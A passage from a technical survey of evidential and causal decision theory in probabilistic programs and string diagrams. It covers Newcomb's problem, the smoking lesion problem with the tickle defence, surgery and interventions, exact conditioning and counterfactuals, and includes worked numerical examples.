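Suppose that the agent two-boxes with probability 1 − ε and that the predictor always foresees the two-boxing. The agent one-boxes with probability ε. It does so either because it changed its mind in a way that the predictor foresaw, in which case the closed box holds $10, or because its hand slipped, which nobody could foresee, in which case the box is empty. If a share λ of the one-boxing is foreseeable, one-boxing is worth 10λ dollars and two-boxing is worth $1. Evidential decision theory (EDT) therefore recommends one-boxing if λ is above 0.1, however small ε is. As ε shrinks to zero, the models for every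 λ approach the same agent, which is certain to two-box. That certainty doesn't determine λ, so the value of one-boxing could approach any amount from $0 to $10.

The other repair is to treat conditional probability as basic, instead of defining P(o | a) as a ratio with P(a) in the denominator. The program above already comes close to this, because its CASE table gives the forecast probabilities for a one-boxer even though the line before it rules one-boxing out. To score one-boxing, we can drop the OBSERVE line and start the program with "choice ← one-box". The score is $8, the same as we would get by observing one-boxing under any prior that gives it positive probability.

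This repair assumes that the one-box row of the table is meaningful for an agent that never one-boxes, even though no record of that agent's own past choices could support the 4/5. It also requires the program to sample the choice first and then use the table to sample the forecast. If the program samples the forecast first, fixing the choice leaves the forecast at its prior, which discards the evidence that EDT is supposed to use.

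### When the action is a number

An agent that has to name a price or pick a number between 0 and 1 faces a different version of the problem. If it picks uniformly from that range, the chance that it picks a number within 0.001 of 0.3 is 0.002, but the chance that it picks exactly 0.3 is zero. Every other exact number also has probability zero. A probability of zero therefore doesn't mean that the agent has ruled a number out, because any number it picks had probability zero.

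A comparator, which lets two equal values through and fails otherwise, does not help here. Di Lavore and Román define one for continuous quantities that satisfies all the axioms, but comparing a continuous variable with a fixed number leaves a total weight of 0.

They respond by starting with an ordinary Markov category, in which no process can fail, and adding a box for every definite value y that observes a wire to be exactly y. They call diagrams with these boxes constrained processes. The main rule is that copying a wire and observing that one copy is y is the same as observing y and then writing y afresh on the other wire. In a program, after OBSERVE(choice = 0.3), later lines can therefore use 0.3 in place of the choice.

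The new boxes come with no numbers attached. The solver gets the numbers from conditionals, which the original category already has:

1. Start with the joint distribution of the agent's choice and some hidden fact, such as the forecast.
2. Split it so that the choice comes first, followed by the hidden fact from its conditional given the choice.
3. The choice now goes to two places, the observation box and the conditional. By the rule above, feed 0.3 into the conditional instead.
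4. The observation box and the choice now form a separate piece with no output. Drop it, and the conditional at 0.3 is the answer.

Di Lavore and Román prove that a solver can rewrite every constrained process as an observation with no output alongside an ordinary process. In their 2025 reworking, Di Lavore and colleagues prove that adding the boxes never makes two different processes in the original category equal.

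These boxes compare a variable with a fixed value, but the line OBSERVE(forecast = choice) in Newcomb's problem compares two random variables. When the solver scores an action x, she observes that the choice is x and can then replace the choice with x everywhere, so the line becomes OBSERVE(forecast = x). Di Lavore and Román can therefore handle their decision problems with definite observations alone.

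### Exact conditioning

In *Compositional Semantics for Probabilistic Programs with Exact Conditioning*, Stein and Staton (2021) had already built a programming language with exact observations of continuous variables. Its variables follow normal distributions (bell curves), and programs can add them and multiply them by constants. The solver tracks the variables' means and how they vary together, and updates both with a standard formula at each observation.

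*Probabilistic Programming with Exact Conditions* (Stein and Staton, 2023) gives the example of a quantity with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, measured with an instrument whose error has a standard deviation of 5. The reading is exactly 40. That reading had probability zero, but the update is well defined and gives the quantity a mean of 42 and a standard deviation of about 4.47.

The same numbers can describe a decision. Suppose that an agent's generosity g has this prior, and that the amount a it gives to charity today, in dollars, is g plus an error with a standard deviation of 5. A sponsor measured g yesterday and has already paid the agent 2g dollars. Generosity accounts for 100 of the 125 units of variance in the gift, so observing a gift of exactly a makes the mean of g

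50 + 0.8 × (a − 50) = 10 + 0.8a.

The agent's expected payoff is then 2 × (10 + 0.8a) − a = 20 + 0.6a. EDT recommends giving as much as possible, although every exact gift has probability zero.

Stein and Staton's method differs from constrained processes in how it treats impossible observations. Their programs check whether the observed value is in the variable's support, roughly the set of values it could take, and fail if it isn't. When there are finitely many cases, the support contains only values with positive probability. The agent that is certain to two-box therefore still can't score one-boxing, so exact conditioning doesn't solve the first problem in this section.

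A normal distribution's support contains every real number, but only in a language limited to normal distributions and linear operations. Conditionals in that language vary smoothly, so the joint distribution fixes their value at every point. If the language allows arbitrary processes on real numbers, someone can change the conditional at a gift of exactly $40 and nowhere else without changing the joint distribution, because that gift has probability zero. The model then doesn't determine the score of giving $40, and Stein and Staton's check rejects the observation.

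Constrained processes have no such check. In the wider setting, the four steps still produce an answer at $40, but it depends on which version of the conditional the solver picked. Most people would automatically pick the continuous version. This is an extra assumption, though it seems harmless when a story describes smooth quantities.

Stein and Staton also treat more programs as equal. In their construction for finite lists of cases, two programs are the same if their weights differ only by a constant factor, so the validity is lost. This doesn't affect EDT, because its scores are normalised averages. But ignoring the factor is safe only if a program can't decide partway through whether to make an observation. Suppose a program flips a fair coin, runs the perfect-predictor model of one-boxing (validity 1/4) only on heads, and returns the coin. Heads then has weight 1/8 and tails 1/2, so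 the probability of heads is 1/5, and we can work out the validity from that probability.

### A prediction that equals the choice

With real numbers, even the condition that the prediction equals the choice can mean more than one thing. Suppose an agent picks a number c and a predictor names a number f, both drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. To model a perfect predictor, we could observe either that f − c = 0 or that f / c = 1, which have the same solutions for positive numbers.

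We can see what each one does by allowing a small error δ and letting it shrink to zero. If f has to be within δ of c, it can fall anywhere in an interval of width 2δ, whatever c is (except very close to 0 and 1), so every choice keeps the same weight. If the ratio has to be within δ of 1, the interval has width 2δc, so larger choices keep more weight.

| Condition | Density of the choice | Mean choice | Chance that c is above 1/2 |
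|---|---|---|---|
| f − c = 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| f / c = 1 | 2c | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The second mean is the integral of c × 2c from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. This is called the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Its original form concerns a random point on a sphere that is known to lie on a particular great circle. Stein and Staton give a version with two independent standard normal variables. If we observe that their difference is 0, each variable follows a bell curve centred on 0, but if we observe that their ratio is 1, each has a density proportional to |x|e^(−x²), which is zero at 0 and has two peaks.

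They resolve the paradox by treating an observation as a statement about a particular quantity, such as "the difference is 0". One observation can replace another if an invertible function turns the first quantity into the second, so observing 2(f − c) = 0 is the same as observing f − c = 0. No such function turns differences into ratios, since pairs of numbers with the same difference can have different ratios. In the language for normal distributions, an equation between two variables always means that their difference is 0. Programs in that language can't divide one variable by another, so they can't express the ratio version.

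The right condition depends on what kind of nearly perfect forecast the "perfect" one idealises. The natural limit is to condition on a difference of zero if the author is keeping games in which the forecast was within a cent of the choice, or on a ratio of one if she is keeping games in which it was within 1%. She can also avoid the issue by sampling the choice and copying it to the forecast. The choice then stays uniform, and the program doesn't condition on an event of probability zero until it scores an action.

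The ambiguity affects EDT less than it appears to in the table. When the solver scores the action of picking exactly 0.3, both conditions leave only the case in which the choice and the forecast are both 0.3. Using the ratio instead of the difference multiplies the weight of each choice c by c. This is equivalent to changing the prior over choices, and that prior cancels.

It does matter for actions described more loosely. Suppose the agent is considering "pick a number above 1/2" and will receive the number it picks in dollars. The expected payoff is $0.75 if the difference is 0, and 7/9 of a dollar (about $0.78) if the ratio is 1. The payoffs differ because the weights of the exact numbers no longer cancel when the action includes many of them.

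### Can a deliberating agent predict its own act?

Some philosophers think that the line "choice ← UNIFORM{one-box, two-box}" is a mistake whatever probabilities it assigns. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision model shouldn't include probabilities for the agent's own acts, and Isaac Levi defended a similar view under the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz examines two of their arguments, one about betting and one about usefulness.

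The betting argument assumes that a probability must be reflected in the odds at which someone would bet. We can test this with the choice between red and white wine at dinner that opens Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), which rejects Spohn and Levi's view. Suppose that a diner values red at 5 and white at 4. A bet on white wins her 2 if she drinks it and loses her 100 if she doesn't. She should accept the bet and drink white, for a total of 6. For an event outside her control, accepting these odds would require a probability of at least 100/102, or about 98%. Another bet wins her 0.5 if she drinks white and loses her 0.01 if she doesn't. Winning would bring her total to only 4.5, so she should refuse this bet and drink red. Refusing would normally indicate a probability below 2%. Her decisions depend on the size of the prize rather than the odds, so they don't reveal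 any single probability of drinking white.

Rabinowicz and Hájek both reject the conclusion that she has no such probability. The example does show that bets are a poor way to measure the probability, because accepting the first bet changes what she will drink. But a friend who knows her habits could estimate the chance that she orders red, and it's hard to see why she couldn't agree with the friend's estimate while she reads the wine list.

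The other argument is that probabilities for one's own acts are useless for choosing between them. The programs partly support this premise, since the prior cancels, so someone who agrees with Spohn and Levi can still calculate what EDT recommends. But these probabilities could exist even if they are useless for choosing. James Joyce accepts that beliefs about one's own acts play no part in justifying a choice, but thinks they help to bring it about. On his view, an agent can't reach a decision without forming beliefs about what it will decide, and these beliefs tend to make themselves true. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, is also unconvinced by the case against such probabilities.

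Rabinowicz separates the strong thesis that a deliberating agent assigns no probabilities to its options from a weak thesis that it assigns none of them a probability of 0 or 1. The weak thesis would rule out the agent that is certain to two-box. Levi replies that even the weak thesis is false. The weak thesis can't be right as worded, because when an agent picks a real number, every option has probability zero, yet all of them are open. A better requirement would be that the agent has not ruled out any option.

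*Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) objects that Hájek misses the most plausible version of the view and the puzzle behind it, which is how an agent that is still deciding can take account of evidence about what it is likely to do. Suppose an agent learns that 99% of people like it take both boxes. A program with a fixed table of hit rates gives the agent the same scores whether it applies the statistic to itself or ignores it, so the programs can't settle how the agent should respond.

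Refusing to assign these probabilities can rule out other probabilities in the model. With hit rates of 80%, the closed box is full with probability 0.2 + 0.6s, where s is the probability that the agent one-boxes. An agent that thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty must therefore have s = 1/2. Someone who denies that s exists must also deny that the agent can have a probability for the box's contents, even though the predictor filled it or left it empty before the agent began to deliberate. This also affects causal decision theory (CDT), because a causal agent can do without such probabilities in Newcomb's problem but not in many other problems.

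The cancellation also applies only to the total probability of an action. The share λ of foreseeable one-boxing and the weights of the numbers above 1/2 are relative probabilities of different ways of performing the same action, so they remain in the score after normalising. An evidential agent doesn't need a probability that it will one-box. But if the predictor could foresee some ways of one-boxing and not others, the agent needs a probability for each way, given that it one-boxes, which is still a prediction about its own behaviour.

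## How does causing an action differ from observing it in these models?

An evidential agent scores an action by what it would expect if it learned that it had taken that action, whereas a causal agent scores it by what would happen if something outside the model made it take that action. Modellers represent this outside influence as an intervention, which sets a variable's value and cuts its dependence on its usual causes.

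### Cutting the line that produces the action

The two questions come apart most sharply when two variables share a cause and neither affects the other. Suppose that a hidden cause is present with probability p, and that x and y both copy it:

```
cause ← yes with probability p, no with probability 1 − p
x     ← cause
y     ← cause
OBSERVE(x = yes)
RETURN(y)
```

The observation removes the cases without the cause, so the validity is p. In every remaining case y is "yes", so "yes" has probability 1 after normalising.

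To intervene, delete the OBSERVE line and rewrite the line that produces x:

```
cause ← yes with probability p, no with probability 1 − p
x     ← yes
y     ← cause
RETURN(y)
```

This program removes no cases, and the probability that y is "yes" is still p. Setting x to "no" also leaves this probability at p, whereas observing that x is "no" would make it 0.

In a diagram, the same edit is called surgery. It removes the box that produces x, discards the wire that fed the box, and inserts a fixed value.

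```
before:   [cause] ──•── [f] ──── x
                    └── [g] ──── y

after:    [cause] ──•── •        [yes] ──── x
                    └── [g] ──── y
```

Sargsyan (2026), in *A Cubical Formalisation of Topos Causal Models*, gives a computer-checked proof that the two answers differ whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1. Statisticians have long known this difference as confounding. Sargsyan challenges a more recent proposal by Mahadevan, who describes an intervention as a smaller model inside the original one. Conditioning produces a smaller model by keeping only the cases in which x is already "yes". Surgery instead leaves the hidden cause as it was and changes how x comes about. The statement "x = yes" is true after both procedures, so a formalism that includes only this statement can't distinguish them.

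Intervening also avoids the problem of actions with probability zero, because the rewritten line works regardless of what the old line contained. A causal agent can therefore score an action that it is certain it won't take.

### The smoking lesion problem

People who prefer evidential decision theory (EDT) like to cite Newcomb's problem, while its critics like to cite the smoking lesion problem. In Di Lavore and Román's version, a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking doesn't cause cancer. Smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility, and cancer subtracts 1000.

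| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −999 | 1 |
| Abstain | −1000 | 0 |

They give no probabilities, so the following numbers are a worked example. Half of all people carry the gene. Every carrier has the desire and gets cancer, and nobody else has either. Of the people with the desire, 80% smoke, as do 20% of those without it.

```
gene   ← UNIFORM{yes, no}
desire ← gene
cancer ← gene
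smoke  ← CASE desire OF
           yes ↦ yes with probability 4/5, no with probability 1/5
           no  ↦ yes with probability 1/5, no with probability 4/5
payoff ← CASE (smoke, cancer) OF …
OBSERVE(smoke = yes)
RETURN(payoff)
```

Before the OBSERVE line, the program has four cases:

| Gene | Smokes | Weight | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.4 | −999 |
| yes | no | 0.1 | −1000 |
| no | yes | 0.1 | 1 |
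| no | no | 0.4 | 0 |

Observing "smoke = yes" keeps the first and third rows, and the average payoff is 0.8 × (−999) + 0.2 × 1 = −799. Observing "smoke = no" gives 0.2 × (−1000) + 0.8 × 0 = −200, so EDT recommends abstaining.

For causal decision theory (CDT), we delete the OBSERVE line and replace the CASE table for smoking with "smoke ← yes". The probability of the gene stays at 1/2, so the score for smoking is 0.5 × (−999) + 0.5 × 1 = −499. With "smoke ← no", the score is 0.5 × (−1000) + 0.5 × 0 = −500. CDT recommends smoking because its score is higher by 1, the value of smoking itself.

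Most people find CDT's answer more sensible here, since giving up smoking can't remove a gene. But people who abstain do much better on average than people who smoke, just as one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers. Someone who one-boxes for that reason has to explain why the same argument doesn't support abstaining.

The two pairs of numbers are answers to different empirical questions. In a survey of people who chose for themselves, smokers would average −799 and abstainers −200. In a trial that assigned people to smoke or abstain by coin toss, the averages would be −499 and −500, because the coin, rather than the desire to smoke, would determine who smoked. Di Lavore and Román give this problem as an example of a class in which CDT outperforms EDT, which is right if performance means the results of the trial.

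### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT can reply that an agent with a desire to smoke would notice it. If the agent feels the desire before choosing, its program needs another line:

```
OBSERVE(desire = yes)
```

This leaves only the two rows with the gene. Smoking then scores −999 and abstaining −1000, so EDT recommends smoking. If the agent notices that it has no desire, smoking scores 1 and abstaining 0, so EDT again recommends smoking. Surgery on the program with the extra line gives the same scores, so the two theories agree.

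This is the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells also used to argue that EDT two-boxes. It works even if the desire doesn't reveal the gene with certainty. If 90% of carriers and 10% of other people have the desire, an agent with the desire has a 90% chance of carrying the gene. As long as the gene affects smoking only through the desire, choosing to smoke is no further evidence of the gene, and the scores are −899 for smoking and −900 for not smoking.

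The defence requires the agent to know its desire very accurately. Cancer is a thousand times as bad as smoking is good, so EDT recommends smoking only if the probability of the gene given smoking exceeds its probability given abstaining by less than 0.001. If, with the original numbers, the agent feels a desire and such feelings match its real desire 90% of the time, the odds that it carries the gene are 9 to 1. Conditioning on smoking multiplies these odds by 4, and conditioning on abstaining divides them by 4. The probabilities are then about 0.973 and 0.692, so smoking scores −972 and abstaining scores −692. EDT therefore recommends abstaining, and would recommend smoking only if the feeling were right at least about 99.97% of the time.

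This gives some force to Lewis's objection that some agents lack such self-knowledge. Horwich's objection, that an agent may not know how its motives produce its choice, matters if the gene also affects how readily people act on a desire. Suppose again that 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers have the desire, but that 80% of carriers with the desire smoke, compared with 60% of non-carriers with it. For an agent that is certain of its desire, the probability of the gene is 12/13 if it smokes and 9/11 if it abstains. The scores are about −922 and −818, so EDT still recommends abstaining.

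The defence is also hard to reconcile with the smoking rates in the story. An evidential agent with perfect introspection smokes whether or not it has the desire, so a population of such agents would show no correlation between smoking and the gene. The 80% and 20% rates must come from people who decide in some other way, and it isn't obvious that an agent should apply them to itself.

Eells's argument seems to work for agents that know their own motives and how those motives affect their actions. For everyone else, EDT still recommends abstaining, but poor introspection does not seem like a good reason to give up something harmless.

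Di Lavore and Román's conclusion that EDT recommends abstaining from smoking raises the question of whether the agent in their model can see its desire to smoke. They describe the gene as a random source with two outputs, the gene and the desire. In their general model, the agent sees part of the environment, and the desire is the natural candidate for that part. They explain EDT's recommendation by a correlation between desire and smoking, which also requires the desire to influence the agent's choice.

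Letting the agent see the desire through a wire to its box isn't enough for the tickle defence. The wire lets the choice depend on the desire, but the rule for scoring an action still averages over agents with and without the desire. If the wire were missing, smoking would be no evidence about the gene, and EDT would give the scores −499 and −500. The wire creates the correlation that makes EDT abstain, and an OBSERVE line on the same wire removes that correlation. Di Lavore and Román accept that EDT "needs careful modelling" to solve this problem.

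### Same probabilities, different surgery

Now suppose that there is no gene and that smoking really does cause cancer:

```
smoke  ← UNIFORM{yes, no}
cancer ← CASE smoke OF
           yes ↦ yes with probability 4/5, no with probability 1/5
           no  ↦ yes with probability 1/5, no with probability 4/5
```

The joint probabilities for smoking and cancer are the same as in the program with the gene: 0.4 for both, 0.1 for each alone, and 0.4 for neither. EDT gives the same scores as before, −799 for smoking and −200 for abstaining. But surgery now leaves the link from smoking to cancer in place, so CDT gives those scores too and recommends abstaining.

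| | EDT: smoke | EDT: abstain | CDT: smoke | CDT: abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene causes both | −799 | −200 | −499 | −500 |
| Smoking causes cancer | −799 | −200 | −799 | −200 |

No procedure could compute both sets of CDT scores from the probabilities of smoking and cancer alone. Surgery therefore has to change the program or diagram itself (the syntax) before anyone calculates the probabilities it represents.

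Some rewriting before surgery is still safe. Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi define surgery as a functor, a map from diagrams to diagrams that preserves how they are joined. Two diagrams that differ only in how the wires bend, or in the order of independent boxes, therefore remain equal after surgery. The same holds for the 2024 programs. Their rules do not fix the meaning of any named box, so any equation proved with them stays true if a box is reinterpreted as "ignore the input and return yes".

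Replacing part of a diagram with another part that has the same probabilities can change the result for a causal agent. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent can use either the choice-first or the forecast-first program, but a causal agent can use only a program whose lines follow the direction of causation.

### Deleting arrows and replacing mechanisms

Textbooks describe an intervention either as deleting the arrows into a variable on a causal graph or as replacing the variable's mechanism with a constant in the equations. Makhija (2026), in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, points out that these can't be the same operation, because deleting arrows doesn't record which value the variable was set to. For example, the graphs for "smoke ← yes" and "smoke ← no" are identical.

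What the two operations share is their effect on dependencies. Makhija counts a variable v as depending on w if changing w alone can change the output of v's mechanism. Let F be the family of mechanisms, Graph(F) the graph of their dependencies, and Fᶥ the family after intervention ι on a set of targets T. Then

Graph(Fᶥ) = Surg(Graph(F), T),

where Surg deletes every arrow into a target. The proof takes each variable in turn. A target's new mechanism is a constant, so it depends on nothing, and surgery deletes all its incoming arrows. The mechanisms and incoming arrows of the other variables don't change.

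In one of Makhija's examples, B is A plus some noise, and C is twice B. Setting B to 7 makes C equal to 14 and does not change A. Only the dependency of C on B remains, just as surgery leaves only the arrow from B to C.

A hand-drawn graph may contain arrows that the mechanisms don't use. A cautious modeller might draw an arrow from smoking to cancer in case there is an effect, then write a table for cancer that ignores smoking. Surgery on smoking leaves this arrow in place, even though cancer doesn't depend on smoking. Makhija proves that surgery on the drawn graph matches the true dependencies if and only if every unused arrow points into a target of the surgery. CDT's scores come from the mechanisms, so the extra arrow doesn't affect them, but it could mislead a reader who looks only at the graph.

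Makhija also proves that an intervention can affect a variable only if it targets that variable or one of its true ancestors, which are the variables that lead to it through a chain of real dependencies. In the program with the gene, smoking isn't an ancestor of cancer, so no intervention on smoking can change who gets cancer. This is why the CDT scores differ by only 1. Intervening on an ancestor may still have no effect. For example, if B copies A, and Y records whether A and B differ, then Y is "no" whatever value someone gives A.

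These theorems cover deterministic models without cycles, and a proof assistant has checked the main ones. To apply them to the smoking program, a modeller would move the randomness into background facts, for example by giving each person a hidden number that determines whether a desire leads to smoking.

### Interventions inside the diagram

In Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi's work, an intervention is surgery that turns one diagram into another, so a diagram can't itself contain an intervention. The surgery always replaces the variable with a uniform random value. Observing a particular value afterwards gives the effect of setting it, because a variable with no causes is evidence only about its own effects. In the smoking program, we could replace the CASE table with "smoke ← UNIFORM{yes, no}" and then observe "smoke = yes". The score would be −499, so EDT's procedure gives CDT's answer when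 it runs on the altered program.

Lorenz and Tull extended the diagrams to a broader class of causal models, but kept interventions outside the language. Sarkis and Zanasi (2025), in *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning*, bring some of them inside. Their diagrams have an additional kind of wire, called a grading wire, which enters a box from below and carries a setting instead of ordinary data. The modeller places an "intervention point" on any wire where someone might intervene. For a variable with the values true and false, the point has these settings:

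| Setting | Effect on the value passing through |
|---|---|
| do nothing | passes it on unchanged |
| a number p from 0 to 1 | discards it and outputs true with probability p, and false otherwise |

An intervention point satisfies three axioms. Setting it to "do nothing" turns it into a plain wire. Setting it to a distribution p cuts the wire and starts a new one with a value drawn from p. If nothing uses the point's output, the point and its setting can be removed.

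With a point on the smoking wire, one diagram covers both theories. The setting 1 gives −499 and the setting 0 gives −500, and any p in between gives −500 + p. "Do nothing" restores the original model, from which we can calculate EDT's scores by conditioning. The conditioning has to happen outside the diagram, because this language only contains processes that always succeed. (Sarkis and Zanasi add a conditioning box to another of their graded languages, which handles choices with unknown probabilities.)

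An intervention point also marks exactly where the intervention takes place, whereas the older surgery replaces every box with a given name. If a model used the same named box for two people's choices, surgery would change both, but intervening at a point on one person's wire would change only that person's choice.

The graded language covers only interventions that cut a variable off from its causes and set its value independently of them. Sarkis and Zanasi interpret each diagram as a table with a separate random process for every possible setting, but some tables of this kind make no sense as interventions. For example, a table could give "true" if nobody intervenes and "false" after every intervention, even one that sets the value to true. No diagram in the language represents this table. It is still unknown whether the three axioms and the usual ones for random processes are enough to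 prove every equation that holds between the tables.

### Learning an intervention's effect without making one

The probabilities of smoking and cancer alone aren't enough to tell whether smoking causes cancer or a gene influences both. Adding a third variable and an assumption about how the three are connected sometimes makes this possible. Jacobs, Széles and Stein (2025) work through a well-known example in *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality*, in which smoking affects cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs. A hidden genetic factor affects both smoking and cancer but doesn't affect tar directly.

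Under these assumptions, the effect of an intervention is

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = Σ P(t | smoke) × Σ P(s) × P(cancer | s, t),

where the outer sum is over tar or no tar (t), the inner sum is over smoking or not (s), and "do" marks an intervention. Every term on the right is an ordinary probability that a survey could estimate without measuring the genetic factor.

A worked example shows how this corrects for the gene. Keep the smoking rates from before, so that 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers smoke, but let 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar. For carriers, the chance of cancer is 0.8 with tar and 0.6 without, and for other people it is 0.4 and 0.2. A survey that can't detect the gene would find these rates:

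| | Tar | No tar | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Non-smokers | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

Half of the population smokes, so the inner sum for tar is 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.6, and for no tar it is 0.5 × 0.52 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.4. Averaging within a column compares people with the same amount of tar and stops smoking from acting as evidence of the gene. Making someone smoke then gives a cancer risk of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, and making them abstain gives 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.42. Surgery on the full model, with the gene visible, gives the same two numbers. The cancer rate is 40 percentage points higher among smokers than non-smokers, but smoking causes only 16 of those points. With the payoffs used above, the added cancer risk still lowers the expected payoff by 160, while the pleasure of smoking adds only 1, so CDT would recommend abstaining.

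Jacobs and colleagues use the survey figures in their example to calculate a cancer risk of about 54% for people made to smoke and 25% for people made to abstain. They derive this result by cutting the hypothetical diagram and rewriting what is left until only observable pieces remain. Sarkis and Zanasi prove a graded version of the result for a general family of diagrams of this shape, which gives the effect of every setting p at once.

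The method works only if every combination of smoking, tar and cancer has positive probability. If tar were present exactly when someone smoked, there would be no smokers without tar to compare with the others, and the calculation would fail. The method also depends on the assumed shape of the diagram, which the same survey can't confirm. A causal agent may therefore be able to calculate its scores from observed frequencies, but only if it first assumes what causes what.

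### Observing one action and imposing another

After acting, an agent may also want to know how things would have gone if it had acted differently. This requires observing a variable at one value and intervening to set the same variable to another. A single diagram can't represent both, because surgery would delete the box that the observation is meant to give information about.

Jacobs and colleagues use a method that Balke and Pearl proposed in 1994. They first move all the randomness in the model into separate sources, so that every other box is an ordinary function. Then they duplicate the functions and connect both copies to the same random sources. They apply the observations to one copy, which represents what happened, and perform surgery on the other, which represents what might have happened.

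One example is a patient who went without treatment and died. If doctors treated every patient regardless of symptoms, 1/4 would survive, and if they treated nobody, 2/5 would. But this patient's chance of surviving with treatment is only 1/46, or about 2%, because the death is evidence about their hidden condition. The two copies of the model share their sources, so that evidence also affects the copy in which the patient is treated. For a patient who survived without treatment, the chance of surviving with it is 49/454, or about 11%, so treatment would probably have killed them.

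In the smoking lesion problem, the gene is one of the shared sources. A smoker who gets cancer can infer that they carry the gene. In the second copy, where they don't smoke, they still get cancer, and their payoff is −1000 instead of −999.

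## Can one model of Newcomb's problem serve rival decision theories?

The program for the smoking lesion problem gives the scores of evidential decision theory (EDT) by conditioning and those of causal decision theory (CDT) by surgery. It can do both because each line produces a variable from its causes. The post-selected program that Di Lavore and Román use for Newcomb's problem has no such line for the predictor. It makes the predictor accurate by deleting the cases in which the forecast and the choice differ. Anyone who wants CDT's answer from this program has to decide whether to set the choice before or after the deletion.

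### Setting the choice before or after the constraint

Ordinary surgery rewrites the line that produces the choice and leaves the rest alone:

```
forecast ← UNIFORM{one-box, two-box}
choice   ← one-box
OBSERVE(forecast = choice)
payoff   ← CASE (forecast, choice) OF …
RETURN(payoff)
```

The OBSERVE line removes the case in which the predictor forecast two-boxing, so the payoff is $10. With "choice ← two-box", the payoff is $1. One-boxing is therefore the better choice, with the same payoffs as under EDT.

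To apply the constraint first, the program needs another variable, here called *usual*, for what the agent would have done without the intervention:

```
forecast ← UNIFORM{one-box, two-box}
usual    ← UNIFORM{one-box, two-box}
OBSERVE(forecast = usual)
choice   ← one-box
payoff   ← CASE (forecast, choice) OF …
RETURN(payoff)
```

Both forecasts remain possible under the constraint, with equal weight, and setting the choice afterwards doesn't change their weights. After normalising, one-boxing is worth 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 0 = $5 and two-boxing is worth 1/2 × 11 + 1/2 × 1 = $6, so two-boxing is now the better choice.

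The order matters because OBSERVE(forecast = choice) is symmetric. It makes two values agree without indicating which depends on the other, or whether both depend on something else. Three causal models produce the same probabilities as the post-selected program once the solver normalises, but surgery on the choice gives different scores:

| Causal model | One-box | Two-box |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast copies the choice | $10 | $1 |
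| The choice copies the forecast | $5 | $6 |
| Both copy a common cause | $5 | $6 |

Setting the choice before the constraint treats the forecast as an effect of the choice, which contradicts the story. Setting it afterwards gives the answer that causal theorists expect, but only because *usual* now stands for something the predictor matched and the agent can depart from. This makes *usual* a common cause, although the modeller hasn't drawn it as one.

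### A disposition behind the choice and the forecast

It is clearer to put the common cause in the program from the start. Suppose that the agent has a disposition to one-box or to two-box, that the disposition fixes its action, and that the predictor reads the disposition with 80% accuracy:

```
disposition ← UNIFORM{one-box, two-box}
forecast    ← CASE disposition OF
                one-box ↦ one-box with probability 4/5, two-box with probability 1/5
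                two-box ↦ one-box with probability 1/5, two-box with probability 4/5
choice      ← disposition
payoff      ← CASE (forecast, choice) OF …
RETURN(payoff)
```

An evidential agent adds OBSERVE(choice = one-box) before the last line. This leaves only the one-boxing disposition, so the closed box is full with probability 4/5. The scores are $8 for one-boxing and $3 for two-boxing, the same as with a fixed table of hit rates.

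A causal agent replaces "choice ← disposition" with a fixed choice. The disposition keeps its prior of 1/2, so the box is full with probability 1/2 × 4/5 + 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/2. One-boxing is worth $5 and two-boxing is worth $6.

This model works for both theories because each line follows the direction of causation and no constraint conflicts with the surgery. However, it assumes that the predictor reads something that exists before the choice, whereas Di Lavore and Román's version doesn't need to specify how the forecast came to be right.

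It also has the same structure as the smoking lesion problem, with the disposition in place of the gene, so the tickle defence applies. Suppose that people act on their dispositions 99% of the time and that the agent knows it is disposed to one-box. The closed box is then full with probability 4/5 whatever the agent does, so under EDT the expected payoff is $8 for one-boxing and $9 for two-boxing.

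### Copies that must agree

Someone could deliberately set the choice before the constraint, even though this looks like a mistake for CDT. The forum post *postCDT* proposes doing this with a Bayes net, a graph of variables with arrows from causes to effects and a probability table for each variable. A post-selected Bayes net also fixes the values of some variables in advance. To score an action, the agent cuts every arrow into its own action, sets the action, and conditions on the fixed values.

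The post's example is a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who reasons the same way. With the payoffs used for Newcomb's problem, each twin gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $11 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Causation isn't circular, so at least one twin can't affect the other's action, and CDT tells that twin to defect. The proposal adds a variable that both actions cause, which is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, and fixes it at 1. Cooperating is then worth $10 and defecting $1, even after the agent cuts the arrows into its own action.

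A comment below the post suggests that the added variable could stand for a logical fact, such as the output of a certain computation. Fixing the variable would then express the requirement that a computation gives the same result wherever it runs.

The post notes that the agent, oddly, cuts the causes of its own action but not those of its copies' actions. The rule might therefore act like CDT for an agent with no copies and like EDT for an agent with some. The comment adds that behaviour in the smoking lesion problem depends on how many copies the agent considers.

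For example, we can modify the original smoking lesion program by giving the agent identical siblings, who carry the gene exactly when the agent does, and fixing their choices to match the agent's. The agent's own action is then no longer evidence about the gene, but its siblings' actions are.

| Matching siblings | Gene, if the agent smokes | Score for smoking | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
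| None | 1/2 | −499 | −500 |
| One | 4/5 | −799 | −200 |
| Two | 16/17 | −940 | −59 |

The agent smokes if it is alone and abstains if it has even one sibling. The rising probabilities also show a fault in the model. If the siblings run one computation, its output is a single piece of evidence, but the net treats each sibling as a separate draw and so counts the same evidence repeatedly. The author also finds the proposal poorly motivated and thinks causal theories add nothing to EDT.

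### Intervening on the decision procedure

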